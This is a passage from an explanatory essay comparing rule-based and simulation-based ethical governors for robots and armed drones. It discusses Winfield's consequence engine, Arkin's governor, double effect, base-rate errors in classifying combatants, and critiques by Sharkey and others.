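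The difference between 0.3% and 2.0% shows the reality gap under nearly ideal conditions. Cameras tracked every robot precisely, and the internal model contained the exact code that the other five robots were running. No one has such an exact model of people, although Blum and colleagues note that simple models can sometimes predict pedestrians on a pavement or crowds in a panic. They expect the gap to be particularly large for visitors wandering around a museum.

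The corridor also shows that a longer forecast can be worse, because errors grow with time and nearly every route through a crowd eventually leads to a near miss. A robot that looked far enough ahead would reject every action and stand still. Blum and colleagues therefore let the forecast horizon vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds. The engine extended it by half after a safe forecast and cut it by a fifth after a dangerous one. The horizon is a safety setting as well as a computing limit, because the robot ignores any harm that would occur after it.

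### The Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the idea to Nao, a small humanoid robot. They implemented the idea as a separate "Ethical Layer" that designers could add to an existing controller. In principle, the layer can evaluate a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221, as well as the individual movements needed to get there. In the experiments, a blue Nao had the layer and a red one stood in for a human. The arena contained two small tables, A and B, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous.

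About once a second, the layer used the direction the red robot faced to infer which table it was heading for. It then considered at most five destinations for the blue robot: the two tables and three points along the red robot's expected path. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* contrasts this small sample with the e-puck's full grid. In the simulation, which was again crude, both robots walked in straight lines and stopped if they came within half a metre of each other.

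The layer scored each robot's safety from *d*, its predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous table:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 with distance from the dangerous table. A robot standing at the table scores 0.08, one 25 centimetres away scores 0.5, and one half a metre away scores 0.92. The layer treated the human as out of danger at scores above 0.75, or beyond about 36 centimetres. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the shape of the curve arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

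The layer ranked the destinations by the sum of the two robots' scores if the human was out of danger and had given no order. Otherwise it used the human's score alone. It intervened only if the best destination scored more than 0.2 above the worst. Four experiments tested whether this scoring method would reproduce Asimov's ranking, which puts human safety before obedience and obedience before the robot's own safety.

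| Experiment | Red robot | Order to blue robot | Dangerous table | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Stands still | None | B, its initial destination | Went to A instead |
| 2. Obedience | Stands still | Go to B | B | Went to B |
| 3. Human safety | Walks to A | None | A | Stopped the red robot, then went to B |
| 4. Safety against obedience | Walks to A | Go to B | A | Stopped the red robot, then went to B |

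In the first experiment, the red robot was safe and scored about 1 whatever happened. Going to B gave the blue robot 0.08, for a total of 1.08, while going to A gave a total of about 2. The gap of 0.92 was well above 0.2, so the layer changed the destination.

The order in the second experiment removed the blue robot's own score from the sum. Every destination then had the same total, so the gap between totals was zero and the layer let the robot walk into danger. In the fourth experiment, the red robot's score depended heavily on whether the blue robot cut it off, so the gap reopened and the layer overrode the order. Once the red robot had stopped, the gap closed and the order took effect again. The layer produced this obedience without a rule requiring it.

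The journal version, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), scores obedience separately and compares the best destination with the second best instead of the worst. The 0.2 margin is now meant to stop the robot from switching back and forth over trivial differences, which might have helped the dithering e-puck. If applied literally, the new test would also keep the ethical layer from intervening when two rescues were about equally good, even if the robot's current course was disastrous. The published runs did not show this problem.

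In the 2016 version, Vanderelst and Winfield sent two red robots, standing in for humans, to the two tables, made both tables dangerous, and had one red robot walk faster than the other. The blue robot went to stop the slow one, although a sensible rescuer would stop the fast one first because the slow one can wait. The layer added up the two humans' scores, and stopping the slow walker scored higher because the robot could stop it further from danger. None of the candidate destinations represented stopping one and then the other. The designers had not foreseen this behaviour and thought it could be regarded as unethical, even though the software worked as written.

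### Learned simulators

Programmers wrote the internal models in all these experiments by hand. Many roboticists now instead use world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict how a scene will change after an action. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a real robot that has to place a can in a basket. Its world model generates video of the attempt from two camera angles. In one case, before the robot had moved, the video showed the can hitting the rim. The model also correctly predicted a successful placement with a purple can that was not in its fine-tuning data.

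*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) describes the system that comes closest to a modern consequence engine. A robot arm in a toy kitchen generates several plans, and a world model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, rejects plans that look unsafe and selects the one that best fits the user's request. If no plan is acceptable, it can call a human, an option that Winfield's evaluation rule lacked. The vision-language model's prompt replaces that rule, so the designers don't have to assign numbers to collisions and falls, but nobody can work through a prompt by hand as they can the table for the hole.

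Better prediction has not solved the problem of judging predicted outcomes. *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (2026) calls evaluating predicted futures a central challenge in training world models, and describes a model that learns by comparing several candidate futures. Some recent governors do not predict outcomes. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, cite the consequence engine as a forerunner, but their software scores a written description of the task instead of simulating what would happen.

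The closest military counterpart is a planning aid. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, use simulations to generate and compare courses of action. People define the ethical measures beforehand and choose the final course of action, but the software has to weight the measures by itself. For this, Akay and colleagues borrow methods based on entropy, which describes how evenly values are spread. These methods usually give a measure more weight the more the options differ on it, which helps to tell the options apart. The drawback is that if every option would kill about the same number of civilians, civilian deaths would hardly affect the ranking, however many there were.

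### What an armed version would have to predict

For the drone above the pickup truck, with four people nearby and a farmhouse beside the road, the candidate actions would include firing different missiles at different angles and times, waiting for a better view, and flying away. The internal model would have to predict the blast and the fragments, how much the farmhouse walls would stop, and where everyone would be when the missile landed. These vary from shot to shot, so the engine would need to simulate each action many times. At ten simulations per action, the e-puck could have compared only three actions instead of 30, though faster computers can solve that problem.

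Simulations cannot supply missing facts. The e-puck's programmers told it where the hole was, but the drone's internal model would contain only the people its sensors or operators had found. If they had missed a family asleep in the farmhouse, the simulation would leave the family out and predict no harm to them from any strike.

The people it did include would be hard to predict. Vanderelst and Winfield think designers can build adequate models of human behaviour for machines with narrow jobs, including military robots. Yet the rescues in their own experiments worked because the red robot walked in a straight line and stopped when the blue one approached. Soldiers under attack have good reason to be less predictable, and they may also be predicting the drone. In Robohub's *the pedestrian experiment*, Winfield describes two robots, each with an internal model, that met head-on. Occasionally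 they kept moving to the same side, as two people on a pavement sometimes do. Unlike those robots, an enemy would also have reason to deceive.

The simulation would also have to cover a much longer period. If the truck carries mortar shells for an attack tomorrow, a 10-second simulation shows no harm from letting it go. It also shows no harm from destroying a power line that a hospital will need tonight. Simulating a full day would capture both harms, but the predictions would have far larger errors.

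The designers would also need a different evaluation rule, because Winfield's would almost never select firing. With only the four people in the model, holding fire is the safest action for all of them, so the rule would select it whether they were farmers or a mortar crew. An armed version would have to weigh harm to some people differently from harm to others and assign some value to military advantage. Simulating the physics doesn't supply those weights or that value. A blast injures a soldier who has just surrendered the same way it injures one who hasn't, so the engine could treat them differently only if something else had already distinguished them.

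## What is the real difference between the two designs?

Arkin's governor looks deontological and Winfield's engine looks consequentialist. Winfield accepts the label for his robot on the advice of the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who read his group's paper. But in the Robohub post that reports her advice, he writes that the robot must follow "harm-minimisation rules hard-coded into it". The simulator only produces scores, and a rule turns them into an action. Winfield calls the robot an "ethical zombie" because it cannot choose how to behave or justify its decisions afterwards.

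A governor that simulates outcomes doesn't even need numerical scores. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, when Dennis, Fisher and Winfield verified the e-puck system in 2015, they converted its scores into logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and who suffered it.

Arkin's governor mixes rules and simulation just as much. Once a shot has passed the prohibitions and obligations, the collateral damage estimator starts with the most effective weapon and works through the release positions that would destroy the target. For each position it estimates the "carnage", meaning damaged buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and friendly troops, and it keeps the position with the least. Arkin's group call this calculation utilitarian. The estimator also applies rules to its forecasts, because it tests every release position against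 the prohibitions and rejects a bomb whose predicted blast would reach a hospital.

### Four separate choices

Underneath the labels are four design choices, and a designer can make each of them independently of the others.

| | Arkin's prohibitions | Arkin's damage estimator | Winfield's e-puck engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of judgment | The present scene | Predicted damage from each release position | Predicted danger to robot and person |
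| Method | One true prohibition blocks the shot | Lowest carnage, up to a limit | Lowest danger to the person |
| Power over the controller | Blocks | Picks the weapon and release position | Can send the robot off its route |
| Source of facts | Hand-written tests | Hand-written weapon data and the scene | A running simulation |

Judging the present works well for some facts and badly for others. Whether a man has his hands up is a fact about the present, so a forecast would only add error. But a missile takes time to arrive. If a child is walking towards the truck, the blackboard may correctly contain no civilian near the target when the missile is fired, while a simulation could predict that the child will be there on impact.

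A veto applies to one action by itself, whereas a ranking compares actions. Winfield's robot drove into the person because a collision scored 4 and a fall scored 10. Under an absolute ban on driving into people, the robot would have stood still or turned away, and the person would have fallen into the hole. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) explains that a ban is attractive because a system that satisfies the constraint is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state. That certainty covers only the state as it is represented in the machine.

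The two designs also differ in whether the governor can propose actions. Arkin's governor can only block, except when it adjusts the weapon and release position, whereas the purpose of Winfield's experiments was to divert the robot from its task. A governor that can only block will never start an attack that the controller did not propose, but it also cannot suggest warning the people in the farmhouse or following the truck to an empty stretch of road. If a governor could propose firing, an error in its internal model could start an attack, so a cautious designer could let it propose only nonlethal actions.

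The last choice is where the facts come from. In Arkin's design, programmers write a test for each assertion, and if nobody has written one for "target is near a dam", no rule can mention dams. A simulation can calculate distances, movements and blast effects without a separate test for each, but someone must still decide which results count as harm. *Practical Challenges* points out that simulation suits physical safety much better than privacy or free will. Surrender is similarly hard to simulate because it depends on what a gesture means.

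### The funeral again

These choices could change the decision about the soldiers at the cemetery, whom Arkin's prototype spared because they were near a cultural landmark. Suppose a simulating governor has three options: fire now, wait until the soldiers leave the cemetery and then fire, or fly on. Winfield's own evaluation rule would almost never select firing, so this governor needs a different rule. Suppose its rule adds 1 point for each soldier put out of action and subtracts 8 for serious damage to the graves, both invented numbers.

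With 20 soldiers and no civilians nearby, firing now scores 20 − 8 = 12. If the internal model predicts a 70% chance that the soldiers will still be together inside the kill zone when they leave, waiting scores 0.7 × 20 = 14. Flying on scores 0. The governor therefore waits, and for now the soldiers are as safe as they were under Arkin's rule.

Now suppose trucks are parked at the cemetery gate, and the model lowers the chance to 50%. Waiting then scores only 10, so the governor fires on the funeral. The trucks would not affect Arkin's prohibition, which depends only on where the soldiers are.

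The verdicts could also differ even if the soldiers' plans stayed the same. If a small missile would hit the soldiers at the edge of the cemetery and leave the graves intact, the simulating governor predicts no damage and allows the shot. Arkin's rule still blocks it because the soldiers are near the landmark. In this case the simulating governor is closer to the treaty, because Arkin's rule is stricter than the law.

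A commander may forbid attacks on cemeteries for reasons that a blast simulation doesn't include. Bombing a funeral might turn a province against the army for years, or the commander may think it indecent. A governor that checks rules can follow the order without representing the reasons for it, whereas one that simulates outcomes would need either a penalty for each reason or the order itself.

### Can a large cost replace a ban?

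The designer could raise the penalty for damaging graves from 8 to 1,000. Firing now would then score −980, and the trucks at the gate would no longer matter. This is an example of what philosophers call "consequentializing", which means constructing a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts as a non-consequentialist moral theory.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe for restating a moral theory's rules as a ranking of outcomes. Anything the theory forbids becomes a bad consequence, and an absolute ban gets a "lexically prior negative weight". Lexical priority works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters match. In this ranking, lives or military advantage matter only if the options are equal with respect to the ban.

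A penalty of 1,000 is weaker than that, because an advantage worth 1,001 outweighs it. Uncertainty weakens it further. If a missile aimed at soldiers outside the cemetery has a 1% chance of straying into the graves, the expected penalty is only 10, so the drone fires to gain 20. Lexical priority is too strict, because even a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the graves would outrank every benefit. Since no missile is perfectly reliable, the drone could never fire within range of a cemetery. Arkin's design avoids both problems by using a preset threshold to convert uncertain evidence to true or false before it applies the rules.

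For an engineer, rewriting a deontological theory in consequentialist form is only a tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls this pragmatic consequentializing and gives the example of Seth Lazar, who rewrites his deontological theory so that he can apply decision theory when information is imperfect. Critics often call the rewritten theory a gimmick, but that does not trouble a pragmatist, who needs only the right verdicts.

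Brown proves that the verdicts cannot always match. He defines a theory as consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of outcomes always places all the right options, and only those, at the top. Write *R*ᵢ(*A*) for the options in a set *A* that are right for agent *i*. A theory fits the definition only if it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: *R*ᵢ(*A*) = *R*ⱼ(*A*), so the same options are right whoever is choosing.
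- No moral dilemmas: *R*ᵢ(*A*) is never empty, so at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one set of options, *y* is never right in another set that also contains *x*.

Agent neutrality rules out the common view that nobody may kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two. A governor that minimised unlawful deaths would approve the killing. Its designer could instead have it count only the drone's own violations. Brown denies that the result is consequentialism, though the name need not matter to a programmer. Even then, if the model predicted that attacking one protected site today would keep the drone from attacking two next week, the drone would attack today. Arkin's prohibitions would block that attack because they apply to the current shot.

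The condition on dilemmas matters less for Arkin's governor because its prohibitions apply only to firing, so holding fire never breaks them. It would matter for a robot that also had rules against inaction. Every option might then break a rule, but a ranking would still put one option first.

Brown illustrates dominance with a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% of the best available well-being. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong. If the option worth 120 is replaced by one worth 60, the cut-off falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right, although the one worth 100 is still available.

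Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer also breaks this condition, so by Brown's definition it is not consequentialist, even though it simulates outcomes. It intervened only if the best option scored more than 0.2 above the worst. With two options worth 1.0 and 0.9, it would let the robot take either. If a third option worth 0.1 were added, it would make the robot take the one worth 1.0.

Some philosophers object to consequentializing even where the verdicts agree. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross held that a broken promise is bad because breaking it is wrong, so a theory that derives the wrongness from the badness reverses the explanation. By contrast, Portmore (2021) argues in *Consequentializing Constraints* that constraints fit more plausibly inside a consequentialist framework. In software, the difference is partly about maintenance. Arkin's constraint record includes the law behind a refusal,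 whereas a penalty of 1,000 is only a number. Nallur warns that a typing error in a utility function that uses such numbers could reverse a robot's priorities.

The larger difficulty for a simulating governor is deciding what counts as an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now usually include everything that would be the case if the act were performed, such as whether it breaks a promise. Winfield's engine recorded positions and collisions, not surrenders. If a designer rewrote the ban on attacking surrendered soldiers as a penalty, the evaluation rule would therefore still need Arkin's predicate to identify those soldiers.

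### Two bombers, one death toll

Philosophers often compare two bomber pilots. The terror bomber attacks a school because the children's deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill the same number of children in the school next door. Suppose each raid shortens the war by a month. The deaths and the military gain are equal, so a score based on those outcomes would be the same for both raids. Yet many people think the terror bombing is murder and the tactical bombing might be permissible.

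The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which originated in Catholic theology. It allows an act with both good and bad effects only if the agent neither intends the bad ones nor uses them as a means to the good ones, and the good outweighs the bad. If the children escaped by luck, the tactical bomber's plan would still succeed, but the terror bomber's would fail. Critics reply that the children die in both cases, and that a pilot's intentions affect how we should judge the pilot, not whether the raid is permissible.

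Article 51 of Additional Protocol I makes a similar distinction. It forbids making civilians the object of attack, and its proportionality test covers only "incidental" harm to them.

Arkin's design includes double intention, Michael Walzer's version of the doctrine of double effect, which also requires attackers to try to reduce civilian harm. The prototype implements this requirement by searching for the release position that causes the least carnage. It doesn't record why anyone wants the attack. It should block a proposal to bomb the school, which is not a military target. But if the terror bomber named the factory as the target and hoped to kill the children, the governor would receive the same proposal as from the tactical bomber.

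Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, put intentions and means into a formal logic, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. Their software approves an action if:

- no rule forbids it;
- its net benefit exceeds a set margin;
- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones;
- no bad effect is a means to a good one.

To test whether the bad effect is a means to the good one, the software deletes every statement about the people and things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does not, the bad effect was a means.

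Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their software on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing one person in front of it. Both actions kill one person and save two. The software approved the switch and rejected the push, and the only condition that separated them was the one against using harm as a means. The switch would save the two even if nobody were on the side track, but pushing works only because the person stops the trolley.

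Simulating each action took about a second, whereas the e-puck simulated 30 actions in about half a second. The logic also could not handle uncertainty.

A simulating governor could also apply the test for means by removing the children from its internal model and running the raid again. The tactical bomber's factory would still explode. For the terror bomber, the model would have to predict that the enemy keeps fighting if the children live, which is far beyond what a simulation of blast and fragments can do.

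Intentions are even harder to recover. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Although the situation, utility function and action are the same, only the car without that liking satisfies the doctrine of double effect. A checker therefore needs access to the system's intentions. Some planning software provides this access because its goal is written down. With an opaque system, the only option is to ask what it intends and trust the answer.

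The HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) project uses causal models instead. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes HERA as combining double effect with consequentialist calculation and the Pareto principle from economics. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds a test of whether an agent treats someone as a means. Nallur notes that people have to write HERA's causal models in advance and that the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change. In this respect, HERA is closer to Arkin's hand-written facts than to Winfield's running simulation.

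Such models can go wrong in ways their designers do not expect. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home controlled by Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. During a fire at night, people can find their way out only if the house turns on the lights. The designers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. The house still did not evacuate people. The doctrine forbade it because having the lights on counted as a bad effect and was also a means to getting people out. The designers had not fully understood this condition when they wrote the model, and they could not agree on how to fix it.

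An armed version would immediately run into the same problem. Killing enemy soldiers is usually a means to a military end. If the software counted every death as a bad effect, as the trolley demonstration did, it would forbid all deliberate killing, including killing that the laws of war allow. Its designers would have to exempt the deaths of lawful targets, so the software would have to identify combatants before it could apply the doctrine.

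### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, would object to an autonomous weapon even if its governor made every decision as well as a conscientious soldier, because a machine cannot act for the right reasons. They compare it to a racist soldier who longs to kill members of an ethnic group and enlists in a just war against them. Something is wrong with sending him even if he kills only lawful targets. A machine has no hatred, but it has no good reasons either, so it is more like a sociopath who obeys the rules without caring about them.

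Purves and colleagues also argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgment. This seems to count mainly against Arkin's design, but Winfield's danger scores also codify the judgment of whoever chose them. The argument might not apply to an evaluation rule learned from examples, because nobody would have to write the judgment down, but the argument about reasons still would.

That argument applies equally to both designs. The simulating governor's engine represents injury as a number, and would minimise any other number in the same way. This governor is therefore no closer to acting for a good reason than the rule-checker is. It may seem closer because it represents what will happen to the person in danger, whereas the rule-checker represents only that a prohibition applies.

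Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough moral advantage over human soldiers could outweigh the objection. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal, and that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. That reply works equally well for either design. A missile fired by a drone crew has no reasons of its own either, although the crew does. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, later examined whether such worries about autonomous weapons are distinct from worries about long-distance weapons that people guide.

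The designs might differ if the reasons of the people who sent a weapon could count as the weapon's own. Arkin's governor permits a shot only under an order that calls for attacks of that kind, so we could at least ask about the commander's reasons. A simulating governor might select an attack using a general formula, even if no one had considered that kind of target. But an order does not reveal the reason behind it. A commander who wanted the schoolchildren dead could give the same order to bomb the munitions factory as one who wished they were somewhere else.

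## Which design better separates fighters from civilians?

Both governors depend on perception software to recognise civilians. Suppose one of the four people beside the pickup truck is a farmer with a hoe, and the software reports him as a fighter with a rifle. Arkin's blackboard then lists the farmer as a combatant, so the rules that protect civilians do not apply to him. A simulating governor models him as an armed fighter, and its evaluation rule counts his death as a military gain. Neither design corrects the mistake. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) makes the general point that autonomous weapons can be precise only if something first sorts potential targets into categories.

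A simulation could compound the mistake of classifying a farmer as a fighter. If fighters in its internal model shoot when they see a drone, it will predict danger from the farmer's next movement.

### When 95% accuracy means 50%

Even a good classifier makes this mistake often where fighters are rare. Imagine a village of 100 people, 5 of them fighters, and a classifier that correctly labels 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. On average it will flag as fighters:

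- 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 fighters;
- 0.05 × 95 = 4.75 civilians.

Anyone the classifier flags is therefore as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. If 50 of the 100 villagers were fighters, about 95% of the people it flagged would be fighters. To reach the same percentage in the village with 5 fighters, the classifier could mislabel only one civilian in 380.

Arkin's governor considers a shot only if λ, its certainty that the target is a fighter, reaches the threshold τ. If engineers calibrate λ on test footage in which half the people are fighters, then in a village where one person in 20 is a fighter, a λ of 0.95 corresponds to only a 0.5 probability that the target is one. The shot would still pass a threshold of 0.95. A simulating governor that used λ as a probability would make the same error. Correcting it requires a prior estimate of the share of fighters in the area, which the army often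 doesn't know in a counterinsurgency.

### How sure is sure enough?

Now suppose that the software reports an accurate probability *p* that a person is a fighter. A governor that judged only by outcomes would weigh the value of a correct strike, *B*, against the cost of a wrongful one, *H*. If holding fire scores 0, the expected score of firing is:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

Firing pays when this is greater than 0, which means when:

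*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If killing a civilian is three times as bad as killing a fighter is good, then *H* = 3*B*, and the governor fires when *p* is above 0.75. But if the person might be a senior commander, the designers might treat killing him as nine times as good as killing a civilian is bad. Then *B* = 9*H*, and the governor fires when *p* is above 0.1, even though nearly nine out of ten people with a *p* just above 0.1 would be civilians. If the designers also count letting a fighter escape as a harm, *C*, the threshold falls further, to *H* / (*B* + *C* + *H*).

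This conflicts with the treaty's presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. The presumption is just as strong when the suspected target is important, but the formula requires the least evidence for the most valuable targets, so a farmer who looked like a commander would be in more danger than one who looked like a private.

The formula also treats status as a matter of degree, so someone with *p* = 0.5 counts as half a target, a category that doesn't exist in law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which sets out a test of how language models choose targets, quotes the US *Law of War Manual*'s statement that objects with both civilian and military uses are "either military objectives or they are not".

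A fixed threshold avoids the conflict because the target's value cannot lower it. However, Arkin's design allows a different τ for each class of target, so the staff could still create a class for commanders and give it a lower τ. A designer could also make a simulating governor's *H* rise in proportion to *B*, which would keep *H* / (*B* + *H*) constant, but this would be equivalent to a fixed threshold and would no longer depend on the predicted outcomes.

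Somebody still has to choose τ, and any value implies a trade-off. The formula gives a τ of 0.95 when *H* = 19*B*. On average, one in 20 people who only just reach that threshold will be a civilian. The software would enforce a τ of 0.8 just as strictly. A commander who needs results and a lawyer who may have to defend them could reasonably disagree about the value, and Arkin's design doesn't specify which of them should set it.

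### Looking again

Simulation has a real advantage when there is time to gather evidence, because it can compare firing now with waiting for a better view. Take a villager whom the classifier has flagged, so that *p* = 0.5. Suppose the drone can take a second look that is also 95% accurate, and whose errors are independent of the first. The expected scores are:

| Option | If *H* = 3*B* | If *B* = 9*H* |
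|---|---|---|
| Fire now | −*B* | 4*H* |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 |
| Look again, and fire only if the second look agrees | 0.4*B* | 4.25*H* |

Looking again scores highest in both columns, and if the second look gives the same result, *p* rises to 0.95. If there is a 10% chance that the villager disappears in the meantime, looking again is still the best option in the first column, at 0.36*B*, but in the second its score drops to about 3.8*H*, below the 4*H* for firing at once. Under the second column's scores, the governor therefore shoots someone who is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter, because the target might get away.

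When λ is too low, Arkin's design also lets the drone use tactics that raise certainty, and it does not allow the search to be cut short because the target is valuable. But the design does not prompt the drone to look again once λ has reached τ. If τ is 0.95 and λ is 0.96, the governor moves on to the next check even if the drone could circle for another hour with no drawback. A simulating governor could choose to keep the drone circling for that hour.

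In either design, a second look helps much less if it repeats the error of the first. A hoe that resembles a rifle at dusk will probably still resemble one a second later, so the drone needs a different angle, sensor or time of day.

Simulation could also help tell fighters from civilians by predicting what people will do. A mortar crew would probably unload a tube and set it up, while farmers would walk into the field. A governor could simulate both and wait to see which forecast came true. Winfield's engine could not do this, because it kept nothing from one cycle to the next, but a designer could add a memory. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a similar use in an imagined scenario. An AI assistant predicts where a vehicle will go and finds an area on the likely route where the vehicle could be validly targeted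 without harming civilians. It then recommends sending a drone for a closer look.

Such forecasts are only as reliable as the patterns they are based on. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after he loaded water jugs into his car. The US military had believed the jugs were explosives. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* compares this with an Israeli strike in Lebanon in November 2023, which killed a grandmother and three granddaughters after the family also loaded water jugs. It says algorithms may have matched both scenes to a pattern from past car bombings, though it concedes that outsiders cannot know how either military chose its target. A governor that relied on such a pattern would have counted the loading of the jugs as evidence of a car bombing.

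### Surrender, wounds and taking part

Some questions about status would remain even if software recognised every object and movement correctly. Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* gives feigned surrender as a standard example of perfidy, which means inviting an enemy to trust in a legal protection with the intent to betray that trust. A fighter feigning surrender raises his hands just as a sincere one does, so a better camera will not help to tell them apart.

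The law makes surrender easier for a machine to handle because protection depends on what a person expresses and does. A machine could accept a gesture of surrender and hold fire unless the person attacked. A false surrender would also do less harm if it put a drone at risk rather than a soldier's life. The machine would still have to interpret the gesture. Raised arms may be a surrender, a greeting or a signal to other fighters, and people also surrender by dropping a rifle or waving a shirt.

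Wounds present a similar problem. A soldier lying still in a ditch may be dead, asleep, badly wounded or taking aim. The law protects him if his wounds leave him unable to defend himself, but not if he is asleep, and a thermal camera may show much the same warm shape in each case. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which proposes machine-readable signs for medical units and wounded soldiers, suggests that software instead recognise people who are actively fighting and exclude everyone else as a target. This fits the presumption of civilian status well. It is also stricter than the law, because it would spare the sleeping soldier, so armies may refuse it.

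The test for civilians who join the fighting is direct participation in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines this as a person's specific involvement in hostile acts, as distinct from the general conduct of the war. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the act must be likely to cause harm of a certain seriousness, must cause that harm directly, and must be meant to support one side against the other.

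In the guidance's example, a civilian who drives a truck full of ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly participating directly in hostilities. He is not if he is taking it from a factory to a port, although the truck itself may be a lawful target. The driver, truck and cargo could look identical in both cases. A rule-checking governor would need a predicate for "is delivering to an active firing position", and someone would have to work out how to evaluate it. A simulation that predicted the truck's route could supply part of the answer.

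But prediction can also lead a governor to attack too early. A civilian loses protection only while taking part in the fighting, which under the guidance includes preparing a specific attack and travelling to it. A farmer does not lose protection because he is generally expected to fight again next week. A governor that scored outcomes over a long enough period would count preventing next week's attack as a reason to kill him today, unless a rule excluded that benefit.

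### Sharkey's objection and Arkin's reply

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, has long argued that machines cannot make these distinctions. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) gives three reasons. Robots' sensors can tell that something is a human but not much else. Programmers have no definition of a civilian to turn into code, because Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Robots also lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers use to interpret what they see. Sharkey thought machines might achieve limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but suspected that matching humans might be computationally intractable.

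Sharkey calls Arkin's governor a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from systems others have yet to develop. That is fair, and it also applies to Winfield's engine, which got its position data from motion-capture cameras. Sharkey goes too far when he says that Arkin's governor has no inference engine, since the prototype had a simple logic interpreter. But the interpreter could only combine statements about a scene, and Sharkey's complaint is that nothing in the governor could produce those statements.

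Sharkey also borrows a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who advised researchers to replace the suggestive names in their programs with meaningless ones, such as "G0034", and see whether anyone was still convinced. The logical form of Arkin's rule on cultural sites then becomes something like G0034 AND G0035. The logic still works, but a reader can no longer assume that the machine has identified anything. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* restated the objection in 2013 and added that even a machine able to recognise uniforms would fail in wars where fighters often do not wear them.

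Arkin replied in the next issue of the same journal. He saw no fundamental scientific barrier to solving the identification problem, and pointed out that declaring a machine impossible does not make it so. He thought a robot could do better than soldiers without a human's full moral faculties, and repeated that it can accept the risk of holding fire when unsure.

Holding fire when uncertain prevents mistakes only when the software reports low confidence. If it identifies the farmer as a fighter with λ = 0.97, this rule does not protect him. Arkin's case therefore depends on machines reporting low confidence when they are likely to be wrong, which is a different ability from being right most of the time.

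Arkin's stronger answer is to restrict the machines to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, and to high-intensity wars between states. The village calculation helps explain why this could work. Where 90 of every 100 people are fighters, the 95% classifier is right about more than 99% of those it flags, even with the same cameras. This reasoning applies best to guarding a demilitarised zone and less well to clearing rooms, because families live in many of the rooms that soldiers clear. A high share of fighters also doesn't help the machine recognise surrender, because a soldier who crosses the line to defect is still wearing a uniform.

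In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. But he thinks such targeting would still be unethical, because the principle of distinction has non-consequentialist foundations. If he is right, making fewer mistakes than soldiers is not enough, so neither a higher τ nor a better simulation would answer his objection.

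### What machines could recognise by 2026

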